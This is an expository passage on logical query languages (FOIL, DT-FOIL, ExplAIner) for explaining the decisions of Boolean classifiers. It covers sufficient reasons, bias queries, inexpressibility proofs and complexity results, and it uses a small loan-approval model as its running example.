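FOIL can now express each question from Arenas's talk about two applicants, u and v, in one line. The formula ∃y (MSR(u,y) ∧ MSR(v,y)) is true when they share a minimal reason, and ∃y (MSR(u,y) ∧ ¬SR(v,y)) is true when some minimal reason for u does not explain v. As before, both are true for u = (1,1,1) and v = (1,1,0).

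FOIL can also express questions about the whole model. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2023), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, define a *determinant feature set*, a set of features whose values always settle the decision, whatever those values are. This requires comparing partial instances that define the same features with different values, such as (1,⊥,0) and (0,⊥,1). FOIL has no predicate for that, but one can define it using pairs like (0,⊥,⊥) and (1,⊥,⊥), which give opposite values to a single feature. Two partial instances define the same features if, for every such pair, either both of them extend a member of the pair or neither does. If SUF(x,y) stands for this condition ("same undefined features"), then

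DFS(x) = ∀y (SUF(x,y) → (AllPos(y) ∨ AllNeg(y))).

For the loan model, job and guarantor are not a determinant set, because (1,⊥,0) does not determine the decision. A determinant set must include all three features. If the form also asked for the applicant's age but the model did not use it, the same three features would still form a determinant set.

A determinant set must contain every feature that can change the decision, and those features are enough by themselves. There is therefore exactly one minimal determinant set, which is also the smallest, so a FOIL formula can define the smallest set by requiring minimality. Sufficient reasons lack this property, as in the example of applicant (1,1,1).

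### Asking about bias

The FOIL paper's longest worked example concerns *protected features*, such as gender or marital status, which should not influence a decision. Arenas and colleagues use a definition from earlier work, under which a decision is biased if changing only protected features can reverse it. They note that this definition misses many other forms of unfairness. For example, a model that ignores marital status but penalises applicants without a joint bank account counts as unbiased.

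To write the query, one needs a formula for "x and y agree on all the unprotected features". Let N be the set of unprotected features. The user supplies two parameters: u has the value 0 on every feature in N, v has the value 1 on every feature in N, and both are undefined elsewhere. Then

Match(x,y,u,v) = ∀z ((z ⊆ u ∨ z ⊆ v) → (z ⊆ x ↔ z ⊆ y)),

where ↔ means "exactly when". The parts of u and v include every way of giving one unprotected feature a value, so x and y match only if they agree on each of those features. The full query is

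BiasedDecision(x,u,v) = Full(x) ∧ ∃y (Full(y) ∧ Match(x,y,u,v) ∧ (Pos(x) ↔ ¬Pos(y))).

Suppose house ownership is protected in the loan model. Then u = (0,⊥,0) and v = (1,⊥,1). The applicants (1,1,0) and (1,0,0) both have a job and no guarantor, but the bank accepts the first and rejects the second, so both decisions are biased. The decision on (1,1,1) is not biased, because with a guarantor, the applicant gets the loan with or without a house. Putting ∃x in front of the formula tests whether the model makes any biased decision, which it does here. To protect a different feature, the bank would change the parameters and keep the formula.

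A decision is unbiased exactly when the applicant's unprotected features are a sufficient reason for it. For the applicant (1,1,0), those features are (1,⊥,0), which do not determine the decision, so the decision is biased.

Arenas and colleagues concede that even simple questions can need long formulas in FOIL, so they designed a more readable syntax, similar to SQL, with names for features and classes. A user can ask in one short statement whether the model accepts at least one married applicant without children, and the software translates the statement into FOIL.

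### Smallest reasons are out of reach

FOIL can define minimal sufficient reasons, but Arenas and colleagues proved that no FOIL formula defines minimum ones, even if the models are restricted to decision trees. The ExplAIner paper, also by Arenas and colleagues, repeats the proof in slightly more detail.

The proof uses models whose features form two blocks, the first with n features and the second with p. Such a model accepts an input if all the features in at least one block are 1. The loan model is the case n = 2 and p = 1, with the job and the house in the first block and the guarantor in the second. These models have decision trees of moderate size. One such tree tests the first block feature by feature and moves to the second block as soon as a feature is 0.

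The input with 1s everywhere has just two minimal sufficient reasons, the first block and the last block. The last block is a *minimum* reason only if p is no larger than n. A formula for minimum sufficient reasons would therefore have to compare the sizes of two blocks that share no features.

In one such model, A, both blocks have N features. In another, B, the first block has N features and the last has N + 1. The last block is a minimum reason in A, where it ties with the first, but not in B. The proof shows that any given FOIL formula gives the same answer for both models if N is large enough, so it must be wrong about one of them.

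How large N must be depends on how deeply the formula nests its quantifiers. Full has a nesting depth, or *quantifier rank*, of 1. MSR has rank 3 once its abbreviations are written out, because it contains a quantifier over SR, which contains a quantifier over Full. For a formula of rank k, blocks of N = 3ᵏ features are enough.

### The game behind the proof

Logicians often prove such results with an *Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game*. Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play k rounds on the two models. In each round, Spoiler picks a partial instance in either model, and Duplicator answers with a partial instance in the other. Duplicator wins if, at the end, the instances picked in A have the same equality and subsumption relations as their counterparts in B, and Pos holds for an instance in A exactly when it holds for its counterpart in B. In this proof, the game starts with two pairs already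 chosen. One pair consists of the all-1s input in each model, and the other consists of the partial instance in each model that defines only the last block.

Each round of the game corresponds to one level of quantifier nesting. Suppose a formula of depth k is true in A and false in B. If it starts with "there is a y", Spoiler can pick a y in A that makes the rest of the formula true, and whatever Duplicator picks in B will make the rest false. If it starts with "for all y", Spoiler picks a counterexample in B instead. After k rounds, no quantifiers are left, and the two sides must differ on some basic statement such as Pos(y) or x ⊆ y. The formula therefore gives Spoiler a way to win in k rounds, so if Duplicator can always survive k rounds, no formula of depth k separates the two models.

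The first blocks of the two models are the same size, so Duplicator copies whatever Spoiler does there. The last blocks differ in size by one feature, so Duplicator can't copy exactly. Each pick by Spoiler splits one of the last blocks into three groups: the features set to 1, those set to 0 and those left undefined. Duplicator splits the other last block the same way, exactly matching the size of any group with fewer than 3ᵏ⁻¹ features and giving each remaining group at least 3ᵏ⁻¹. This is always possible because each last block has at least 3ᵏ features, so at least one of Spoiler's groups has 3ᵏ⁻¹ or more, and Duplicator can make the matching group one feature larger or smaller.

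For example, let k = 2, with last blocks of 9 and 10 features. The threshold in the first round is 3. Spoiler picks an instance that has five 1s, three 0s and two undefined features in the larger block, and Duplicator answers with one that has four 1s, three 0s and two undefined features in the smaller block. In the second round, Spoiler can split each of these groups into three, but the threshold has dropped to 1. If Spoiler splits the five features into groups of 2, 2 and 1, Duplicator can split the four into 2, 1 and 1.

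After the last round, each group in one model is empty exactly when its counterpart in the other is empty. Duplicator therefore wins even if the groups differ in size, because x ⊆ y and Pos depend only on which groups are empty. The relation x ⊆ y fails exactly when some feature defined in x has a different value, or none, in y. Pos depends on whether any feature is undefined and whether each block contains any 0s.

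In both papers, the final step of the proof uses blocks of 2ᵏ features, but the lemma about the game requires at least 3ᵏ. Replacing 2ᵏ with 3ᵏ fixes this without affecting the rest of the argument.

A small change to the models shows that FOIL can't define nearest counterfactuals either. The changed model *rejects* an input if either of the two blocks contains only 0s, and accepts all others, including the input with 1s everywhere. Changing the last block of that input to 0s gives a rejected input, but it is a nearest one only if the last block is no larger than the first. Duplicator can use the same strategy as before.

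### One formula for every model size

The theorem rules out a single formula that works for models with any number of features. If the number of features is fixed, FOIL can define minimum sufficient reasons, because it can describe any particular number of defined features. The 2023 paper contains formulas for zero and one. A partial instance x has no defined features if ∀y (x ⊆ y), since only the completely undefined instance is part of every instance. It has exactly one if it lies directly above that instance, with nothing in between. It has two if it lies directly above an instance with one, and so on.

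One can therefore ask whether an applicant has a sufficient reason with at most one feature, and the same formula works for a model with three features or three thousand. In the loan model, the answer is yes for (1,1,1), because of the guarantor, and no for (1,1,0). To define a *minimum* reason for models with three features, one lists the cases: y has one feature and no reason has zero features, or y has two features and no reason has fewer than two, and so on up to three.

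For a 784-pixel image, the list would have hundreds of cases, and building up the sizes in this way would nest them ever more deeply. Software could generate such a formula, but it would need a new one for each number of features. That would defeat much of the purpose of a query language, because the user would no longer have one short definition of an explanation, and results on data complexity, which assume a fixed query, would no longer apply directly. Later languages avoid the problem by adding a predicate that compares the sizes of partial instances.

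### Counting and comparing models

Arenas and colleagues knew from the start that FOIL also can't express proportions. It can express that the model accepts all completions of a partial instance, some of them, or at least three, but not that the model accepts more than half. AllPos and AllNeg are both false for an applicant with a stable job who gets the loan in three of four possible cases, just as they are for one who would get it in one case out of a thousand. FOIL therefore can't express SHAP scores, a popular measure, based on such counts, of how much each feature contributes to a decision.

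The FOIL paper proposes adding numerical queries such as

#y.(x ⊆ y ∧ Pos(y)),

which returns the number of accepted completions of x. For (1,⊥,⊥) in the loan model, the result is 3. SHAP scores would also require a way to go through all subsets of the features and combine the counts, and the paper suggests a recursive mechanism for this.

FOIL also has only one Pos predicate, so a formula can refer to only one model. Arenas and colleagues suggest giving each model its own. With Pos₁ and Pos₂ for an old and a new version of the bank's classifier, ∀x (Pos₁(x) ↔ Pos₂(x)) would be true exactly when both versions make the same decision on every applicant. Adding a parameter would limit the comparison to one kind of applicant, such as those without a guarantor. Arenas and colleagues warn that such an extension can change the complexity of answering queries in nontrivial ways. Two decision trees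 may be easy to query separately, but answering a question about both requires taking into account how their branches overlap.

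## How hard is it to answer a FOIL query?

FOIL's variables range over all 3ⁿ partial instances of a model with n features, about 10¹⁶⁷ for n = 350. In the FOIL paper, Arenas and colleagues therefore looked for algorithms that work on the model itself instead of enumerating these instances.

One pass through a decision tree is enough to answer simple queries such as ∃x Pos(x) or AllPos. Queries become harder to answer when they set conditions on several related inputs at once.

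### Surviving any single change

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a certain kind of applicant can get a loan approval that wouldn't be reversed by changing any single entry on the form. The general question is whether a given partial instance can be completed to an input that the model accepts and would still accept if any one feature were changed.

To write this in FOIL, one needs a formula for "x and y differ on exactly one feature". Let x ⊂ y mean that x ⊆ y and x ≠ y. Then

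Adj(x,y) = x ⊂ y ∧ ¬∃z (x ⊂ z ∧ z ⊂ y)

means that y defines exactly one more feature than x. Two different full instances differ on one feature if some partial instance lies directly below both, as (1,⊥,1) does for (1,1,1) and (1,0,1):

Diff(x,y) = Full(x) ∧ Full(y) ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∃z (Adj(z,x) ∧ Adj(z,y)).

The query is then

∃y (x ⊆ y ∧ Pos(y) ∧ Stable(y)), where Stable(y) = ∀z (Diff(y,z) → (Pos(y) ↔ Pos(z))).

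In the loan model, only (1,1,1) is accepted and stable. The other three applicants with a guarantor would lose the loan without one, and (1,1,0) would lose it without the job or without the house. The query is therefore true for the eight partial instances that can be completed to (1,1,1) and false for every partial instance that contains a 0.

Testing whether one input is stable takes only n + 1 runs of the model. Finding the right completion is harder, and Arenas and colleagues proved that the query is NP-hard on both decision trees and OBDDs.

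The proof turns a propositional formula into a tree. It uses clauses with three literals, but the smaller formula (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q) shows the idea. The tree's features are p, q and one switch for each clause, s₁ and s₂. The tree tests s₁ first. If s₁ is 0, it accepts exactly when p ∨ q is true. If s₁ is 1, it tests s₂. If s₂ is 0, it accepts exactly when ¬p ∨ q is true, and if s₂ is 1, it accepts without testing p or q.

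Suppose the query is applied to (1,1,⊥,⊥), with the features in the order s₁, s₂, p, q. The tree accepts every completion, and changing p or q doesn't alter the decision. Changing a switch to 0 sends the input to the corresponding clause, so the decision stays the same only if p and q make that clause true. A completion is therefore stable exactly when its values for p and q form a satisfying assignment. For example, (1,1,1,1) is stable, but (1,1,1,0) is not, because the tree rejects (1,0,1,0).

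For clauses with three literals, the tree needs at most four tests per clause, so it stays small. A fast algorithm for the query would therefore also solve SAT. The tree can test its features in one fixed order, so it is also an OBDD. Limiting the number of variables in a query doesn't make it easier to answer either, since Arenas and colleagues found an equivalent formula that reuses just two variables.

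### Queries with one kind of quantifier

The stability query mixes "there is" with "for all". Arenas and colleagues showed that a query takes polynomial time to answer on decision trees and OBDDs if it contains only existential quantifiers, none of them under a negation. The same holds for purely universal queries, because a universal statement is false exactly when a counterexample exists.

The algorithm relies on the small vocabulary. Whether the quantifier-free part of a query is true depends only on which variables satisfy Pos and which instances contain which others. A fixed query allows only a fixed number of such patterns. The algorithm goes through the patterns that make the query true and, for each one, tries to construct matching instances:

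1. For each containment that must fail, it chooses a feature on which it fails, trying all the possibilities in turn.
2. It copies values between instances wherever one must contain the other.
3. For each variable that must satisfy Pos, it looks for an accepting leaf that agrees with the values fixed so far.
4. It leaves all remaining features of the other variables undefined, which keeps Pos false for them.

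Step 3 can use any suitable leaf, because no other instance contains a full instance, so the choice can't cause a conflict later. For example, with u = (1,⊥,⊥) and v = (⊥,⊥,1), the query ∃x (Pos(x) ∧ u ⊆ x ∧ ¬(v ⊆ x)) asks for an accepted applicant with a job and no guarantor. The condition u ⊆ x sets J to 1, and ¬(v ⊆ x) sets G to 0. The loan tree has an accepting leaf for these values, and that leaf requires H = 1, so the algorithm finds (1,1,0).

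The running time is polynomial for each fixed query, but the exponent grows with the query because step 1 may have to try every feature for each containment that must fail.

This fragment can't express much, and can't even define Full. In a model that has one feature and rejects everything, the instances (⊥), (0) and (1) are related to each other just as (⊥,⊥), (0,⊥) and (1,⊥) are in a model that has two features and rejects everything. Any existential formula that is true of (0) is therefore also true of (0,⊥), because the corresponding witnesses are available, even though only (0) is full.

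### The prototype and its tests

Arenas and colleagues implemented this algorithm in C++ and compared its answers with a brute-force program's on random models. For the timing tests, they trained 24 decision trees on random yes/no data with random labels. The trees had 10 to 350 features and 100, 500 or 1,000 leaves. The 60 random queries had one to four quantified variables, either all existential or all universal, and combined Pos and ⊆ with "and", "or" and "not".

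Each query ran five times on every tree, and the times were averaged. The mean was 0.213 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.169, and no case took more than 2.5 seconds on a small personal computer with 2 GB of memory. The number of features affected the time most, which fits the worst-case analysis.

A second test used 20 handwritten queries on trees with up to 400 leaves, trained to predict whether secondary-school students get good final grades. One query checks whether the model ever predicts good grades for a student who drinks heavily on weekdays, and another checks whether it predicts good grades for every male student. The prototype converts the numerical features in these data to yes/no features, and the query syntax includes Full. Such queries took less than a second.

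The easy fragment is fast in practice at these sizes. The sizes are realistic, since trees with more than 1,000 nodes are rare among the best performers on standard datasets. However, trees trained on random labels may differ in structure from those trained on real data. The random queries also contained neither AllPos nor a mixture of quantifiers, so the timings do not cover sufficient reasons, stability or bias, the queries that motivated the language.

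### Adding AllPos and AllNeg

To make the fragment more useful, Arenas and colleagues allow existential queries to use Full, AllPos and AllNeg as basic predicates. They call the result ∃FOIL⁺, and its universal counterpart ∀FOIL⁺. A query can then express that something is a sufficient reason without any further quantifiers. Expressing that the reason is minimal takes only a universal quantifier, because for an accepted applicant it means that no smaller part of the reason satisfies AllPos.

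Whether ∃FOIL⁺ is tractable depends on the type of model, and they proved that just two queries settle the matter. For any class of models, every ∃FOIL⁺ query takes polynomial time if and only if these two do. One of them, PartialAllPos(x,y,z), is true if some partial instance u contains x, satisfies AllPos and contradicts neither y nor z. The other, PartialAllNeg, has AllNeg in place of AllPos. Two partial instances don't contradict each other if a single instance contains both, so one can write these conditions with existential quantifiers alone. If y has a 1 and z has a 0 on the same feature, u has to leave that feature undefined. The query thus lets the user fix some features through x and keep others undefined through y and z, and it asks whether some choice for the rest guarantees acceptance.

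For example, let x = (⊥,⊥,⊥), y = (⊥,⊥,1) and z = (⊥,⊥,0) in the loan model. The query is then true if some choice of job and house secures the loan both with and without a guarantor. It is true here because u = (1,1,⊥) secures the loan in both cases.

These two queries are enough because the earlier algorithm still works with one added step. When a variable must satisfy AllPos or AllNeg, the algorithm has to fill in the variable's open features so that it does, which is the same problem as answering the two queries.

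This step is easy for perceptrons. A feature open to choice contributes at best the larger of 0 and its weight, and a feature that must stay undefined contributes at worst the smaller of the two. A guarantee exists exactly when the sum of these contributions and those of the fixed features reaches the threshold. As a perceptron, the loan model has weights of 1 for J, 1 for H and 2 for G, and a threshold of 2. With J and H open and G undefined, the total is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which meets the threshold. Every query in ∃FOIL⁺ and ∀FOIL⁺ can therefore be answered in polynomial time on perceptrons.

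Both test queries are NP-hard on decision trees and OBDDs. The proof again encodes a propositional formula, this time with a few address features at the top of the tree whose values determine which clause is checked. Two address features, for example, lead to four clauses. If the address features must stay undefined, acceptance is guaranteed only if the values chosen for the other features satisfy all four clauses, and therefore the whole formula.

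Some queries in the fragment are still easy to answer on trees. One is checking a minimal sufficient reason, because it is enough to drop one feature at a time and test whether the rest still suffice.

Arenas and colleagues showed that some queries are also hard for perceptrons, since deciding whether a perceptron makes any biased decision is NP-hard. The query compares two inputs on all their unprotected features, which takes a universal quantifier inside existential ones. Suppose the unprotected features have weights 3, 5 and 8, the only protected feature has weight 1, and the threshold is 12. The protected feature can change a decision only if the others add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. With a threshold of 13, they would have to add up to 12, which is impossible, so the model would be unbiased. Deciding whether such a bias exists means solving the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard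 for large weights.

The same query is easy on a decision tree. An algorithm can check, for every pair of an accepting leaf and a rejecting leaf, whether their paths require different values for some unprotected feature. If any pair has no such conflict, the model is biased.

### Diagrams of bounded width

Another way to make queries easier to answer is to restrict the models and keep the whole language. Arenas and colleagues proved that every fixed FOIL query takes polynomial time on complete OBDDs whose width stays below a fixed bound. An OBDD is *complete* if every path tests every feature, and its *width* is the largest number of nodes that test the same feature. The earlier 59-test diagram for an odd number of 1s among 30 features is complete and has width 2. The loan model also has a complete diagram of width 2.

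The proof builds a single diagram for the query. Each node has three branches, for 0, 1 and ⊥. The diagram reads the first feature of every variable in the query, then the second feature of every variable, and so on. This order lets it check x ⊆ y one feature at a time with almost no memory. Combining conditions with "and" or "or" keeps the width bounded.

To remove "there is a y", the construction drops the tests on y and tracks all the nodes that some choice of y could have reached. A diagram of width w has at most 2ʷ such sets of nodes at each stage, so its width can grow from w to 2ʷ. Three rounds can take a width of 2 to 4, then 16, then 65,536. These widths don't depend on the number of features, so the theorem holds, but the bound gives no reason to expect fast answers for deeply nested queries.

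Many small trees have no narrow diagram. For the tree with the switches, a diagram needs a separate node for each clause after it has read all the switches, so its width grows with the number of clauses.

### Hard queries at every level

The 2021 result left open how much harder than NP a FOIL query on a decision tree could be. The polynomial hierarchy gives an upper limit. Moving all of a formula's quantifiers to the front leaves a part that is fast to check, so evaluating a fixed formula is in some level of the hierarchy. The level depends on how often "there is" and "for all" alternate.

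In their 2023 paper, Arenas and colleagues proved that for every level of the hierarchy, there is a fixed FOIL query that is hard for that level on decision trees, so no single level is enough for the whole language.

The proof starts from *quantified Boolean formulas*, which put alternating quantifiers in front of a propositional formula, as in "there is a p such that for all q there is an r such that …". Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard hard problem for each level. Quantifiers can also go in front of a decision tree. For the loan tree, ∃{J,H} ∀{G} means that some choice of job and house secures the loan for both values of G.

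The reduction starts with a formula whose first and last quantifiers are "there is" and whose body consists of three-literal clauses joined by "and". It replaces the clauses with the tree containing the switches and adds "for all values of the switches" after the last quantifier. The tree accepts for all settings of the switches exactly when every clause is true, so the new formula has the same truth value as the original.

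This adds a block of quantifiers without raising the level. A final "for all" takes little computation on a tree, because following all the open branches checks every completion at once. The 2023 paper does not account for this and places the problem one level too high. Arenas and colleagues give the correct level in the ExplAIner paper. The error does not affect the theorem about all levels.

The remaining step is to write the statement in FOIL. The user supplies one parameter for each block of features, with 1s on that block and ⊥ elsewhere. The formula SUF from the previous section, which is true if two partial instances have the same undefined features, then restricts each quantifier to its block. For two blocks, a simplified version of the formula is

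∃y₁ (SUF(x₁,y₁) ∧ ∀y₂ (SUF(x₂,y₂) → ∀z ((y₁ ⊆ z ∧ y₂ ⊆ z) → Pos(z)))).

With x₁ = (1,1,⊥) and x₂ = (⊥,⊥,1), this expresses the statement about the loan tree, and y₁ = (1,1,⊥) makes it true. Each further block adds a quantifier, so every level has its own formula, which works for trees of any size.

A polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, used as an NP oracle, can't answer every FOIL query on decision trees unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that all its levels above some point are the same. Most complexity theorists consider a collapse unlikely.

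### Are decision trees still interpretable?

People often choose decision trees because they consider them easy to interpret. Arenas and colleagues argue that their hardness results help us judge how robust this claim is. The table shows the results for three types of model, where "hard" means that at least one query of that kind is hard.

| Queries | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Complete OBDDs of bounded width |
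| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only existential or only universal | P | P | P |
| The same, with Full, AllPos and AllNeg | NP-hard | P | P |
| All of FOIL | hard for every level of the hierarchy | NP-hard | P |

The results refute the strong claim that every reasonable question about a decision tree has a quick answer, since the stability query is short and has an obvious use. The formulas for the higher levels are much less natural, and a loan officer is unlikely to ask a question with a long chain of alternating quantifiers. The trees that make the queries hard are also artificial, and a tree trained on data may not resemble them.

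A person can still follow an applicant's path through a decision tree, and the features tested on that path always form a sufficient reason for the decision, though often not a minimal one.

The full FOIL language is also poorly suited to comparing types of model. Every fixed FOIL query stays within the polynomial hierarchy for any Boolean model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network with yes/no inputs. Decision trees already have hard queries at every level of that hierarchy, so the full language hardly separates them from neural networks. Small fragments separate them better, since even ∃x Pos(x) is easy on trees but NP-complete for binarised neural networks.

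## How can a language express smallest explanations and still be checked with a SAT solver?

FOIL can't define minimum sufficient reasons, and some of its queries are too hard to answer with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. In their 2023 paper on decision trees, Arenas and colleagues derived two requirements for a practical language from these limitations. The language must express the common notions of explanation and let users combine them. For each fixed query, a program must also be able to find the answer in polynomial time with an NP oracle, so it can make at most polynomially many calls. In his 2025 talk, Arenas also asked for a simple syntax in which every notion of explanation corresponds to one query.

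Unless P = NP, a language that can define minimum sufficient reasons cannot also offer the stronger guarantee of polynomial-time evaluation without an oracle. The ExplAIner paper shows this by starting from an NP-complete problem, deciding whether an applicant accepted by a decision tree has a sufficient reason with at most k features. The construction adds k + 1 new features at the top of the tree. The new tree accepts if all of them are 1 and continues with a copy of the old tree as soon as one is 0. The applicant is given a 1 on every new feature, so the new features are a sufficient reason by themselves. They are a minimum one exactly when the applicant has no sufficient reason with k features or fewer in the old tree. A polynomial-time check for minimum reasons would therefore also solve the NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

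### Comparing sizes

The missing ingredient is a relation that compares partial instances by size. Arenas and colleagues write e ≼ e′ if e has at most as many defined features as e′, and e ≺ e′ if it has fewer. In the loan model, (⊥,⊥,1) ≺ (1,1,⊥), although neither instance contains the other. A minimum sufficient reason is then

MinimumSR(x,y) = SR(x,y) ∧ ∀z (z ≺ y → ¬SR(x,z)).

Replacing ≺ with ⊂ gives the definition of a minimal reason.

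A language needs both relations because neither can be defined using only the other. If some formula defined ≼ using only ⊆, then FOIL could define minimum sufficient reasons, which the game argument rules out. Now suppose we swap (1,⊥,⊥) and (⊥,⊥,1) and leave the other 25 partial instances of the loan model unchanged. Both have one defined feature, so the swap doesn't affect whether any statement about ≼ is true. But (1,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (1,1,⊥) is true and (⊥,⊥,1) ⊆ (1,1,⊥) is false, so no formula that uses only ≼ can define ⊆.

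### Formulas that don't mention the model

Many useful predicates, such as Full and SUF, depend only on the partial instances and not on the model's decisions. Arenas and colleagues proved that a program can check any fixed formula over ⊆ and ≼ in polynomial time, however its quantifiers alternate and even though they range over 3ⁿ partial instances.

The proof replaces instances with counts. Write the instances one above the other and look at the columns. For x = (1,1,⊥) and y = (⊥,1,1), the columns are (1,⊥), (1,1) and (⊥,1). With two instances there are nine possible column patterns, and with k instances there are 3ᵏ. Both relations depend only on how often each pattern occurs:

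- x ⊆ y holds if no column has a defined value in x and something different in y.
- x ≼ y holds if y has at most as many columns with ⊥ as x.

A quantifier adds a row. To choose an instance z, one divides the columns of each pattern into three groups, where z has 0, 1 or ⊥. "There is a z" therefore becomes "there are whole numbers that add up to the given counts". Take the formula for two instances being consistent, meaning that a single instance extends both:

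Cons(x,y) = ∃z (x ⊆ z ∧ y ⊆ z).

No value of z works in a column where x has 1 and y has 0, or where x has 0 and y has 1, so there must be no such columns. Every other pattern leaves a suitable value for z. The formula is therefore equivalent to the statement that the counts of these two kinds of column add up to 0.

In general, the translation produces a formula of *Presburger arithmetic*, the theory of whole numbers with addition and order but no multiplication. Every such formula is equivalent to one without quantifiers that may also test remainders, such as whether a number is even. For a fixed query, one can compute this equivalent once, before seeing any model. After that, the program only has to count column patterns and check a fixed list of sums and remainders.

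The remainder tests are necessary because a formula using ⊆ and ≼ can test whether the number of features is even. The formula requires two partial instances that have no defined feature in common, together cover all the features and are the same size. Such a pair exists only if the number of features is even. This formula distinguishes n from n + 1 for every n, which is a problem for the 2023 version of the proof because it assumes that a formula of fixed depth can't distinguish any two sufficiently large numbers of features. The Presburger proof in the 2026 paper doesn't use that assumption, so the theorem stands.

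The term "polynomial" makes this approach sound more practical than it is, because five variables already give 243 patterns, and eliminating quantifiers can make a formula enormously longer. In the 2023 paper, Arenas and colleagues judged their general algorithm to be of theoretical interest only. Their prototype has handwritten encodings for common predicates.

### Quantifying over the nodes of a tree

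Adding ≼ to FOIL makes the language more expressive but no easier to evaluate, so something else has to go. The 2023 paper restricts the quantifiers. Its basic language, DT-FOIL, is for decision trees only. Each node of a tree corresponds to the partial instance that records the answers on the way to it. The loan tree that tests G first has seven nodes:

- the three tests, (⊥,⊥,⊥), (⊥,⊥,0) and (1,⊥,0);
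- the two accepting leaves, (⊥,⊥,1) and (1,1,0);
- the two rejecting leaves, (0,⊥,0) and (1,0,0).

Outside the formulas over ⊆ and ≼, DT-FOIL quantifiers may range only over nodes or accepting leaves. A program can try them all, so every fixed DT-FOIL query takes polynomial time to evaluate.

AllPos remains available under this restriction. A partial instance x satisfies AllPos if every leaf consistent with x accepts, and AllNeg if every such leaf rejects. The table shows the check for three partial instances of the loan tree.

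| Leaf | Decision | Can (1,⊥,⊥) reach it? | Can (1,1,⊥) reach it? | Can (⊥,0,0) reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (⊥,⊥,1) | accept | yes | yes | no |
| (0,⊥,0) | reject | no | no | yes |
| (1,1,0) | accept | yes | yes | no |
| (1,0,0) | reject | yes | no | yes |
| Result | | neither | AllPos | AllNeg |

The algorithm finds these leaves in one pass through the tree, following both branches wherever the tested feature is undefined in x. No path tests a feature twice, so every leaf the algorithm finds is reached by at least one completion of x.

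Determinant feature sets also become easy to check. A set of features determines every decision exactly when each accepting leaf conflicts with each rejecting leaf on some feature in the set. In the loan tree, (1,1,0) and (1,0,0) conflict only on H, (1,1,0) and (0,⊥,0) only on J, and (⊥,⊥,1) and (0,⊥,0) only on G, so the set needs all three features.

But DT-FOIL can't define minimum sufficient reasons unless P = NP, because all its queries take polynomial time. Q-DT-FOIL therefore lets users put unrestricted quantifiers in front of a DT-FOIL formula, as long as they are all "there is" or all "for all". Users can then join such formulas with "and", "or" and "not". The definition of MinimumSR above has this form.

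Unlike FOIL, these two languages depend on the form of the model. For example, (1,⊥,⊥) is a node of the second loan tree, which tests J first, but not of the tree that tests G first.

### The three layers of ExplAIner

ExplAIner, which Arenas and colleagues published in July 2026, again treats the model as a black box. Its vocabulary replaces nodes with the basic predicates AllPos and AllNeg, alongside ⊆ and ≼. Arenas's 2025 talk describes an intermediate version, GD-FOIL, whose quantifiers range over single features instead of nodes.

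The *atomic layer* of ExplAIner consists of all first-order formulas over ⊆ and ≼. The *quantified layer* starts from combinations of atomic formulas, AllPos and AllNeg. A user may put "there is a partial instance x" in front of these combinations without restriction, but "for all x" may range only over partial instances with exactly one defined feature, which satisfy the atomic formula Single(x). A model with n features has 2n of these, compared with 3ⁿ partial instances in total. The user also may not negate a formula after adding a quantifier to it, because negating "there is" would bring back the unrestricted "for all".

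The *top layer* allows that negation, because it contains all combinations of formulas from the quantified layer using "and", "or" and "not". A query can therefore contain an unrestricted "for all", but it can't nest one inside an unrestricted "there is", or the other way round.

If AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time for a type of model, then evaluating any fixed formula in the quantified layer is in NP. A proof of a "yes" answer lists partial instances that satisfy the "there is" quantifiers, with separate ones for each choice of single features where needed. The number of cases is polynomial because the formula is fixed.

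The stability query from the previous section fits into this layer. It checks whether a partial application x has a completion that the bank accepts and would still accept after any single change. This can be written as "there is a completion y of x that satisfies AllPos whenever any one of its features is removed". FOIL's bias query also fits because it needs only one unrestricted "there is" and the formula Match is atomic.

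The ban on nesting excludes some reasonable questions. A user can give ExplAIner a partial instance y and check whether it is a minimum sufficient reason for both of two applicants. But the natural way to ask whether such a y exists is to put "there is a y" in front of MinimumSR, and the syntax forbids this because MinimumSR contains an unrestricted "for all". The 2023 paper gives this question as an example of a combination that a good language should express. The ban does not prevent a user from asking the same question about minimal reasons, because a reason is minimal if dropping any single feature makes it insufficient, and a restricted quantifier can express that.

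### Writing the common explanations

ExplAIner defines a sufficient reason (SR) as FOIL does, except that it uses AllPos(x) and AllNeg(x) instead of Pos(x) and ¬Pos(x). The formula for MinimumSR stays the same but uses this version of SR.

A nearest counterfactual requires comparing Hamming distances, which ≼ can do indirectly. Let GLB(x,y,w) mean that w is the largest partial instance contained in both x and y:

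GLB(x,y,w) = w ⊆ x ∧ w ⊆ y ∧ ∀v ((v ⊆ x ∧ v ⊆ y) → v ⊆ w).

If x and y are full instances, w defines exactly the features on which they agree, so a larger w means a smaller distance. The formula

LEH(x,y,z) = Full(x) ∧ Full(y) ∧ Full(z) ∧ ∃w₁ ∃w₂ (GLB(x,y,w₁) ∧ GLB(x,z,w₂) ∧ w₂ ≼ w₁)

therefore means that y is at least as close to x as z is. For x = (1,1,1), y = (0,1,0) and z = (0,0,0), the shared parts are (⊥,1,⊥) and (⊥,⊥,⊥), so y is closer. Since LEH uses only ⊆ and ≼, it belongs to the atomic layer. A nearest counterfactual y for x is then

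NearestCF(x,y) = Full(x) ∧ Full(y) ∧ ¬(AllPos(x) ↔ AllPos(y)) ∧ ∀z ((Full(z) ∧ ¬(AllPos(x) ↔ AllPos(z))) → LEH(x,y,z)).

If we remove the negation signs before the two equivalences and swap y and z in LEH, the formula instead defines the most distant input with the *same* decision. For the applicant (1,1,1), this is (0,0,1), someone who has neither the job nor the house but still gets the loan.

An applicant's feature value is *necessary* if every sufficient reason for the decision contains it, and *relevant* if at least one minimal sufficient reason does. For the rejected applicant (0,0,0), the minimal sufficient reasons are (0,⊥,0) and (⊥,0,0). The missing guarantor is necessary, while the missing job and the missing house are relevant but not necessary. For (1,1,1), all three feature values are relevant and none is necessary.

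The formula for necessity is

NF(x,y) = Single(y) ∧ Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ¬∃z (SR(x,z) ∧ ¬(y ⊆ z)).

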